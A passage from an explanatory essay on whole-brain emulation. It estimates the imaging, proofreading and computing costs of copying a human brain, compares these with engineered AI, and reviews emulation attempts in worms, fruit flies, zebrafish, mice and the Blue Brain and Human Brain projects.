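The cost is even less certain. A microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If each microscope lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years would take 47,500 microscopes and cost between $48 billion and $950 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report rates of $1,000 to $5,000 per hour for existing microscopes, and at those rates the same work would cost at least $1.7 trillion. A project this large would presumably pay much less per hour than a university laboratory.

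### Expansion microscopes

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer details. Such a microscope normally can't distinguish two points closer together than about 250 nanometres. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel, attach its molecules to the gel and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly. If it grows 16-fold in every direction, points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart. A whole human brain expanded this much would fill about five cubic metres.

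In 2025, researchers used a light-microscopy method called LICONN to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace the neurons. At that speed, one microscope would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take roughly 890,000 microscope-years. That is several times slower than electron microscopy, but the researchers used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, compared with 17 million for LICONN, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's detail, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, and the microscopes needed to scan it in one year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

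Nobody has combined them yet. ExA-SPIM's images are far too coarse to trace every neuron, and the cost estimate leaves out preparing the tissue, storing the images and tracing the cells. Nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain, where uneven swelling could distort the wiring.

Researchers can scan a brain faster if they don't need to see synapses. A group of laboratories in Asia and Australia plans to map a human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single X-ray beam would cover a whole brain in a little over two years. But its voxels have 27,000 times the volume of those in the calculation above, so the map will show where cells are and where their long fibres run, but not which neurons connect.

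### Tracing the neurons

People have to correct the tracing software when it splits one neuron into several pieces or joins separate neurons together. Even rare mistakes matter, because a fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images and a single error may attach everything beyond it to the wrong cell.

In the largest human sample so far, a cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. The average for a whole brain could be quite different, because about 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small, while correcting even the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex can take 40 hours.

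For years, proofreading was expected to cost far more than imaging. Schons describes a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which estimated that a mouse wiring map would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI program that has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. On high-quality images, it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. The same improvement for the human brain would reduce the 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion. Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which implies 18 billion hours. Outsourced proofreaders cost $10 an hour, so proofreading a human brain would cost between $36 billion and $180 billion.

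The non-profit laboratory E11 Bio wants to make mistakes easier to catch by labelling the neurons. A virus carries genes for a random selection of marker proteins into each neuron, which acts as a barcode along the whole cell. If a fibre disappears at a damaged slice, software can look for the same barcode on the other side. With 25 markers there are about 34 million possible barcodes, so roughly 2,600 neurons in a human brain would share each one, but software could usually tell them apart by their positions. Delivering the genes is harder, because the virus has to reach almost every neuron while the brain is still alive, and one recent virus injected into the blood reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

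Schons expects a first mouse brain map to cost at most a few hundred million dollars with proofreading mostly automated. Scaling that up about 1,000 times for a human brain gives roughly $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. These human estimates assume today's prices for microscopes and storage. Schons also estimates that the first human emulation could cost only tens of billions in total, which would require those prices to fall.

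### What a scan leaves out

Besides the wiring, a modeller needs to know how each cell responds to incoming signals. The most direct way to find out is to record every neuron in the living brain. Measuring each neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion values a second. The largest recordings so far measure about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex twice a second, which produces about two million values a second, less than one eight-millionth of the human figure.

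The main obstacle to recording every neuron in a human brain is physical access. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve individual cells only 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings will never be possible. Storage is a smaller problem, since a day of complete recordings would take about 3 exabytes, much less than the scan.

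If they are right, modellers will have to infer from dead tissue how neurons behave. Some evidence suggests they can. In 2021, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. Researchers would need similar relationships for many more cell types and properties, and could look for them in small animals whose brains they can both record and map.

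Molecular labels would help with this. Researchers can wash expanded tissue with antibodies that stick to chosen proteins and glow. They have mapped more than 20 proteins in one sample by staining and imaging it repeatedly. Each round adds another set of images, so a scan with 30 labels would produce about 30 times as much data as a greyscale one. Schons thinks the copy might need hundreds of labels, which would make imaging the largest cost again.

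Finding the rules of plasticity requires separate experiments, in which researchers stimulate a neuron in a known state and measure how it has changed hours or days later. No one knows how many measurements are needed. If each cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and 100 million would cost $10 billion. The rules are probably similar from one person to another, so most of this money would be spent only once, but each new person would need a new scan.

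### Text is a different kind of data

Developers of engineered AI start with data that people have already written and stored. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A token takes up roughly four bytes, so these collections come to about 60 and 145 terabytes. A collection of 200 trillion tokens, near the top of the range for today's largest models, would take up 800 terabytes, and the images from a human brain scan would take up 3 million times as much.

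This comparison is little help in judging which route is harder, because text is material to learn from, whereas a scan records what one brain had already learned by the time its owner died. A wiring map is therefore better compared with a trained model's file of weights. The largest models of late 2025 had around a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so a human wiring map would be roughly a thousand times larger. The training text corresponds to everything that person saw, heard and did, which a scanner never has to collect.

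Losing data also does more harm to a brain scan than to a text collection. A developer can lose 1% of a text collection and replace it with something similar, and the trained model will hardly change. If a scanning team loses 1% of its slices, the gaps interrupt a huge number of fibres, and no other brain contains the missing connections. Developers can also use the same text collection to train any number of new designs. Researchers could run an emulation built from a brain scan as many times as they liked, but they would get the same person each time unless they understood the wiring well enough to change it.

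A brain scan and training text can't substitute for each other. A developer could in theory train a network to imitate a working emulation, but someone would have to build the emulation first.

### Computing power to run a copy

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second was for simulating the brain's functions, not copying a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, though that software might be very hard to write.

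A copy has to do more work, and the amount depends on its level of detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap put the requirement anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The top of this range is a thousand trillion times the bottom, so as a forecast it is almost useless. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the question by working out two examples:

- The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike.
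- The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how channels in the membrane open and close. Its synapses run low on transmitter during rapid firing and then recover.

Both models advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. In the detailed version, each synapse has three changing quantities, and updating them takes about eight operations. Each neuron takes about 345. This gives:

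synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10⁴ ≈ 0.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
total ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the computation because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron, so simplifying the neurons saves little. Schons estimates that even the simplest model of a human brain needs around 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

An emulation could need more computing power than either example, because both leave out long-term plasticity, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some researchers also model neurons with hundreds of compartments. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than the whole detailed model above. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, in detail finer than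 a single cell, that ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer.

These totals also cover only running the model. Researchers must first fit it by adjusting its unknown values until its behavior matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much computing this would take, so emulation has no figure comparable to the computing needed to train a model, which AI developers can calculate.

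### Why memory becomes the limit

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, is still a common yardstick. It performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, holds 80 gigabytes in fast memory and reads about 3 terabytes a second from it. If each synapse takes 16 bytes, the detailed model needs:

- 210,000 chips to do the arithmetic
- 34,000 chips to hold the 2.7 petabytes of synapse data
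- 9 million chips to read all of that data 10,000 times a second

The chips would therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for data. This problem, known as the memory wall, has been growing for decades. Every two years, peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

Most of the reading is unnecessary if neurons fire about once a second, because very few synapses then receive a spike in any given step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 800 times less than before. The neurons still need updating at every step, and they now account for most of the total of about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

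The whole model therefore needs about one-fortieth as much computing power. A reduction of several orders of magnitude is possible only for the synapses, or for a model with much simpler neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the reduction is "several orders of magnitude" even for the detailed model, but that can't be right if its neurons still need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Event-driven programs also read far less data, but the machine still has to store every synapse, including the idle ones, so memory capacity becomes the limit. Adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles the data for each synapse, because the program has to store that synapse's recent activity, and brings the total to more than 5 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely could cut this to about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill the memory of a little over 40,000 H100s. Nobody has tested whether modellers could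 also delete the weakest synapses without changing behaviour. If they could, 1 to 2 petabytes might be enough, and the model would fit on 12,500 to 25,000 H100s.

So the detailed copy would need roughly 12,500 to 44,000 H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, running it would cost about $25,000 to $88,000 an hour. Schons independently gives 20,000 chips for the simplest human model, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would reduce the first estimate to about 3,500 to 12,000 chips. The American supercomputer El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can perform 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so in theory one existing machine is large enough to run the copy.

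Performance in practice has been much worse. In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 48 trillion synapses on 14,012 chips. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips had to keep waiting for one another's spikes. Even if communication between chips took no time, a detailed copy on 20,000 H100s would take about 11 microseconds to update its neurons for each 100-microsecond step of simulated time, so it could run at most about nine times faster than a person. With communication included, it would probably run only a few times faster.

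### Training and running engineered AI

A language model needs most of its computing before anyone uses it. For each token in the training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so its training took:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

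The models of 2026 are far more capable but haven't needed vastly more computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

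An H100 multiplies large tables of numbers, the kind of arithmetic used in language models, about 15 times faster than it does ordinary operations. H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same number of operations would run the detailed brain copy for 83 days if the copy updated every synapse at every step, or for about ten years if it were event-driven. The copy would use its chips less efficiently because its calculations are too irregular for the faster arithmetic.

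Developers run many experiments to decide what to train, and these use computing power in addition to what the released model's training requires. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, it needs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly 8,000 times less than the event-driven copy. Its weights fit on 8 to 16 H100s, which can serve many users at once. Llama 3.1 is much less capable than a person in many ways, so this doesn't establish how much computing an AGI would need. A stronger system may also write thousands of tokens before answering, or divide a task among many copies of itself, but it would have to use thousands of times more computing than Llama 3.1 before it needed as much as a brain copy.

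Engineered AI is also getting cheaper faster than its hardware is improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could use less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reproduce a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

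Brain copies would benefit from cheaper chips, but they have fewer ways to reduce computation through better algorithms. An engineer can replace a language model's whole design if a different one scores as well. Someone emulating a brain can skip idle synapses or round numbers, but has to preserve the way the brain works. If they replace a circuit with a procedure that gives the same outputs with less computation, that part of the copy becomes a functional simulation.

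Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second suggests how much less computing power AI could need if it didn't copy the brain. Reaching that speed would take about 150 H100s, or ten if all the work suited the chip's faster arithmetic. That is thousands fewer chips than a copy needs, but still far more than the $1,000 of hardware he expected to be enough by about 2025.

### Brain-sized computing as a benchmark

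Forecasters have often tried to predict when AGI will arrive by estimating when computers will match the brain's computing power. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected machines as intelligent as people by around 2010. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was based on the computing a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, on the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra assigned each estimate a probability and then estimated when someone could afford that much computing.

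Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such figures are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. A brain and an AI program use computing power in different ways, so there is no reason to expect them to need similar amounts. He compared the method to predicting that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on about that much. The computing power an AI needs also depends on what its designers know, and could range from far less than a brain uses, if their methods are good, to far more than evolution used, if they are poor.

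Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's method was useful mainly for setting rough limits on when transformative AI would arrive. If developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by crude trial and error, they have at least one plausible way to build transformative AI, and a cleverer method would only make it come sooner. Using the method this way doesn't require AI to work like a brain.

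Later developments mostly support Yudkowsky's objection to using such a figure to pick a date. Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022 without producing a machine that could do everything people do, and the sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms is much larger than Cotra assumed. These developments don't refute Karnofsky, because a limit can be correct even if AI arrives well before it. But his argument assumes that crude trial and error would work at that scale, and this can't be established by counting a brain's operations.

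The objection is much weaker for a brain copy. A copy has to carry out the brain's own processes, so the brain's size does determine how much computing the copy needs. The table's chip count is based on the detailed, event-driven copy, and its figure for running engineered AI is based on Llama 3.1.

| | Copy of a human brain | Kurzweil's functional simulation | Engineered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 2.4 zettabytes of images | Studies of each brain region; no total | About 60 to 800 terabytes of text |
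| Size when finished | 2 to 5 petabytes | About 1 terabyte | About 2 terabytes for a trillion weights |
| Other requirements | Activity recordings, molecular labels, plasticity rules | An account of what each region does | Practice tasks and human feedback |
| Computing before use | Fitting the model; no reliable estimate | No estimate | Under 10²⁶ FLOP for most 2026 Claude models |
| Computing in use | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second |
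| H100 chips in use | About 12,500 to 44,000 | About 10 to 150 | 8 to 16, shared among users |
| Largest known cost | About $100 billion for the first wiring map | No estimate | About $140 million in chip rental for 10²⁶ FLOP |

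## What happened when researchers tried to copy small brains

Researchers already have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly, and models of either animal's brain run on ordinary computers. Copying these brains doesn't take the resources that put a human copy out of reach. If a copy can work before anyone understands what the original brain does, it should work first in these animals.

### A worm with 302 neurons

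The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It crawls, looks for food, sleeps, and learns to approach smells it has encountered with food. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the job, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this map combines parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps of individual worms showed that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

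OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, combined the wiring with models of ion channels and a three-dimensional body. Scientists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels electrically, so the team filled in many values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from its nervous system to its body, so it can't react to what it touches or smells. It doesn't seek food or warmth, and it doesn't learn.

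BAAIWorm, which a group in Beijing published in 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the values for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. A program then adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. It could set a connection to either excite or inhibit the next cell, regardless of what was known about each neuron's transmitter.

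The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. It moves forward less well when the researchers delete its synapses and gap junctions, so those connections matter. But the researchers used a fitting program to set what the connections do, so the experiment can't show how the worm would behave based on its wiring alone. The model has no other behaviours, and its synapses don't change with experience.

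### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

Worm modellers often don't know whether a synapse excites or inhibits, how strongly it acts, or how quickly its effect fades. They also can't use the standard spiking-neuron model, because most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses the wiring. Its neurons release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small signalling molecules that can affect any cell with a matching receptor, even without a synapse between them. Scientists have so far identified 461 matching peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release signalling molecules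 outside synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

Better recordings would help modellers fill these gaps, but the worm is hard to record. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half of its neurons, and less than a third when it moves freely. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

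Some researchers have tried to predict neural activity without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what each neuron would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The survey estimates, from the rate at which more data reduced the errors, that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would predict only the worm's neural activity, not what the animal senses or does.

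### The fruit fly's feeding circuit

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the connectome took 33 person-years. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

The model is very simple. Each of its more than 127,000 neurons follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule, with electrical values taken from earlier studies. The effect of neuron A on neuron B is:

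effect = sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × W

The sign is +1 if A excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Other researchers had trained software to predict each neuron's transmitter from microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues used the predictions to assign the signs. W, the strength of a single synapse, is the same everywhere in the brain and is the only number they fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

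Researchers tested the fly-brain model by switching on its taste neurons and comparing the neurons that responded with recordings from real flies. They also silenced neurons in the model to find which were needed for feeding, and compared the results with flies in which the same neurons had been silenced genetically. In living flies, they used light to activate neurons and checked whether the predicted behaviour followed. They ran similar tests on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that the model agreed with experiment in 91% of 164 cases. It also made the new prediction that a little-understood class of taste neuron inhibits feeding. In a companion study, the model helped identify separate circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

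This is the best evidence so far for the copying thesis. The model included no account of how a fly decides to eat, and it used only one fitted number for 50 million synapses. The fit relied on a known fact about feeding, but that alone can't explain 91% agreement on everything else, especially on grooming.

The model is still much simpler than a fly's brain. All its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, while a real brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other cells. In the model, a hungry fly and a full one would respond to sugar in the same way. The model doesn't learn, and the behaviors it was used to study, feeding and grooming, are fairly direct reactions to a taste or a touch.

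It may be possible to simulate such reactions correctly while the rest of the brain is silent. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a 2024 mathematical analysis of the wiring, found that activity is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on each other. Other analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. If the groups really are that independent, modellers can get many circuits working one at a time. Researchers can only find out by stimulating real neurons.

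### A visual system trained on a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took a different approach to the missing numbers. They combined two partial maps of the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. The same small circuit repeats in each column of the lobe, so they could extend the combined map to 721 columns and about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They used gene activity to infer which neurons excite others and which inhibit them.

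The researchers couldn't tell from the wiring how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is, or how strongly each type acts on another. They inferred these values, rather than measuring them, by assuming that the circuit's function is to detect motion. They ran scenes from an animated film through the model and adjusted the values until a second, smaller network could use the model's activity to compute the direction and speed of movement at every point.

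The researchers then compared the model's individual cell types with results from decades of experiments. The model's neurons had divided into those that respond to brightening and those that respond to dimming, as in real flies. Two well-studied types, T4 and T5, responded to movement in particular directions. The model did much worse when the researchers gave it incorrect signs or wiring, so the task alone could not have produced these results.

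This result supports a moderate version of the function-first view, that a correct guess about what a circuit computes can make up for many missing measurements. The guess was quite small, though, and the researchers didn't need a theory of how the fly detects motion. In Marr's terms, they supplied the function and the wiring, and training found values that made the procedure work. The result also doesn't show that the guess was necessary, because someone who had measured all the missing values might have managed without it.

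The method depends on knowing what task a circuit performs, and the motion circuit was a favourable case because scientists had studied it for so long. Nobody could specify the task as precisely for much of a fly's brain or nearly all of the human cortex.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to infer function from wiring. He traced which inputs reach which cells, and predicted that six types of neuron in the optic lobe help the fly see shapes and that they respond to the angle of an edge. Experimenters would need to check these predictions. His reasoning also relies on ideas from earlier vision research, such as cells tuned to particular angles, so the paper is better evidence that theory can help people read a connectome than that they can read one without theory.

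Cowley and colleagues built their model from behaviour, without using wiring data. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males, and trained a network with one unit for each type. When the training data came from a male with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit. The units' activity showed a 35% correlation with recordings from real neurons. Behaviour therefore contains some information about brain activity, but the model left most of the neurons' activity unexplained.

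### A fly model in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined three published models: Shiu's brain model, the motion-vision model, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan.

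The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. A few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, set the fly's speed and direction or start it grooming. A motor neuron triggers feeding.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the new position changes what the fly senses.

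The controllers therefore produce the walking movements, while the brain model influences where the fly goes and when it stops to groom or eat. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the model uses only a handful, and the team manually set how strongly each of those affects the body. Eon Systems calls the visual input "decorative" for now because it hardly influences behaviour, and says the work doesn't prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

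Some of these gaps exist because the map is incomplete. FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's Andregg said the team couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a LessWrong post, asks how the brain could control the body without a nerve cord, and whether the model reproduces known internal signals, such as the patch of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

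Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that a simulated fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain has been copied accurately. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly, wiring 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though the worm's nervous system does not control legs.

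All the learning took place in the added network, and the authors think that a randomly connected brain would have worked equally well. They didn't test this, as one of their reviewers pointed out. Two other reviewers suggested that the worm's circuits might have helped, since crawling and walking are both rhythmic. Making a worm's brain steer by sight might be harder. Even so, the experiment shows that lifelike movement isn't evidence of a faithful copy when a trained network connects the brain to the body. Vaxenburg and colleagues had already trained an artificial network with no fly wiring to make a simulated fly walk and fly.

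How far this counts against Eon depends on what the company trained. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces, but Eon describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's description is right, the signals to feed and groom still come from the brain model's wiring, as they did in Shiu's original study, and adding a body provides little evidence either way. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the motion-vision model, told The Transmitter that it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

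The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, which uses the fly connectome as the layout of an artificial network that makes a simulated body walk and turn. To show that the wiring matters, researchers would have to compare such a network with a same-sized network whose connections have been scrambled.

Newer maps should reduce the guesswork. One covers the roughly 166,000 neurons of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Another, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the brain and nerve cord connect to the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that coordinate behaviour without relying on one central controller. If that is right, a copy of the brain alone leaves out part of what determines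 how a fly moves. In 2025, Brunton's group used simulations based on wiring to identify a circuit that generates the walking rhythm. This is better evidence for copying than a walk produced by training would be.

### Zebrafish and mice

A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can watch nearly its whole brain. ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, taken about once a second while it saw nine kinds of visual display. The benchmark tests how well models predict the activity that comes next. They are more accurate one step ahead than over longer periods, and in one case training on two other fish didn't help. In a September 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the same fish's connectome, or wiring map, in about a year. Researchers could then test whether knowing an animal's wiring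 improves predictions of its brain activity.

Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) have already done something similar for one circuit. They mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of one zebrafish's brainstem that controls eye movements. They built a very simple model in which the strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses, and used earlier experiments to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in other fish, which the team checked against recordings from 20 animals.

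Another zebrafish project, simZFish, included the least wiring detail and went furthest outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues built the model from recordings of behaviour and brain activity, with each unit representing a population of neurons. It controlled a swimming robot that held its position in moving water using only its cameras. This is close to what Kurzweil calls a functional simulation.

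The largest combined record of wiring and activity in a mouse brain comes from the MICrONS project, published in 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. That volume, around 0.2% of the brain, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and by January 2025 people had corrected its tracing of the axons, the branches that carry signals out, for just over 1,700 of them. Most of the map was still uncorrected.

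Models can predict activity in this part of the brain without using the map. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to simulate neurons there, rather than emulate them, using recordings made while mice watched films. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to new films, and its units came to respond most strongly to particular angles, much as real neurons do.

A simulation of the cortex can match one measurement of brain activity and still fail to match another. In 2020 an Allen Institute team modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The model reproduced typical firing rates and responses to moving patterns. Three years later, another team found that it didn't reproduce measurements of how current flows through the layers of the cortex. That team corrected the mismatch by changing the strengths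 of connections and adding feedback from other areas. A much larger simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, couldn't copy an individual animal's wiring because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex down to single synapses.

### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brains from the cells up. In a 2009 talk he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The project's best-known work was on rat cortex, and one of its last large models contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

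The team had no connectome of that tissue. They placed 60 types of neuron at the densities found in real brains, gave each a realistic shape, and connected neurons whose branches came close together. They then removed connections until the density of synapses matched experimental measurements. They used recordings from slices of tissue to set how each neuron and synapse behaved. The model's activity resembled that of a living rat, both at rest and in response to simulated whisker movements. It also reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers silenced chosen neurons.

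The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such wiring is realistic only statistically. The resemblance in activity doesn't prove that the model's settings are right. The model also can't contain anything a rat has learned, because it isn't a copy of any particular rat. The project ended in 2024 with useful software and models of brain tissue, but no simulated human brain.

In 2013 the European Union selected Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, for a ten-year programme expected to cost about €1 billion. Its most prominent goal was to simulate a human brain. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and scientific direction. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards building shared tools. It ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired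 chips, and EBRAINS, an online platform for data and models. It did not simulate a human brain in the sense Markram had promised.

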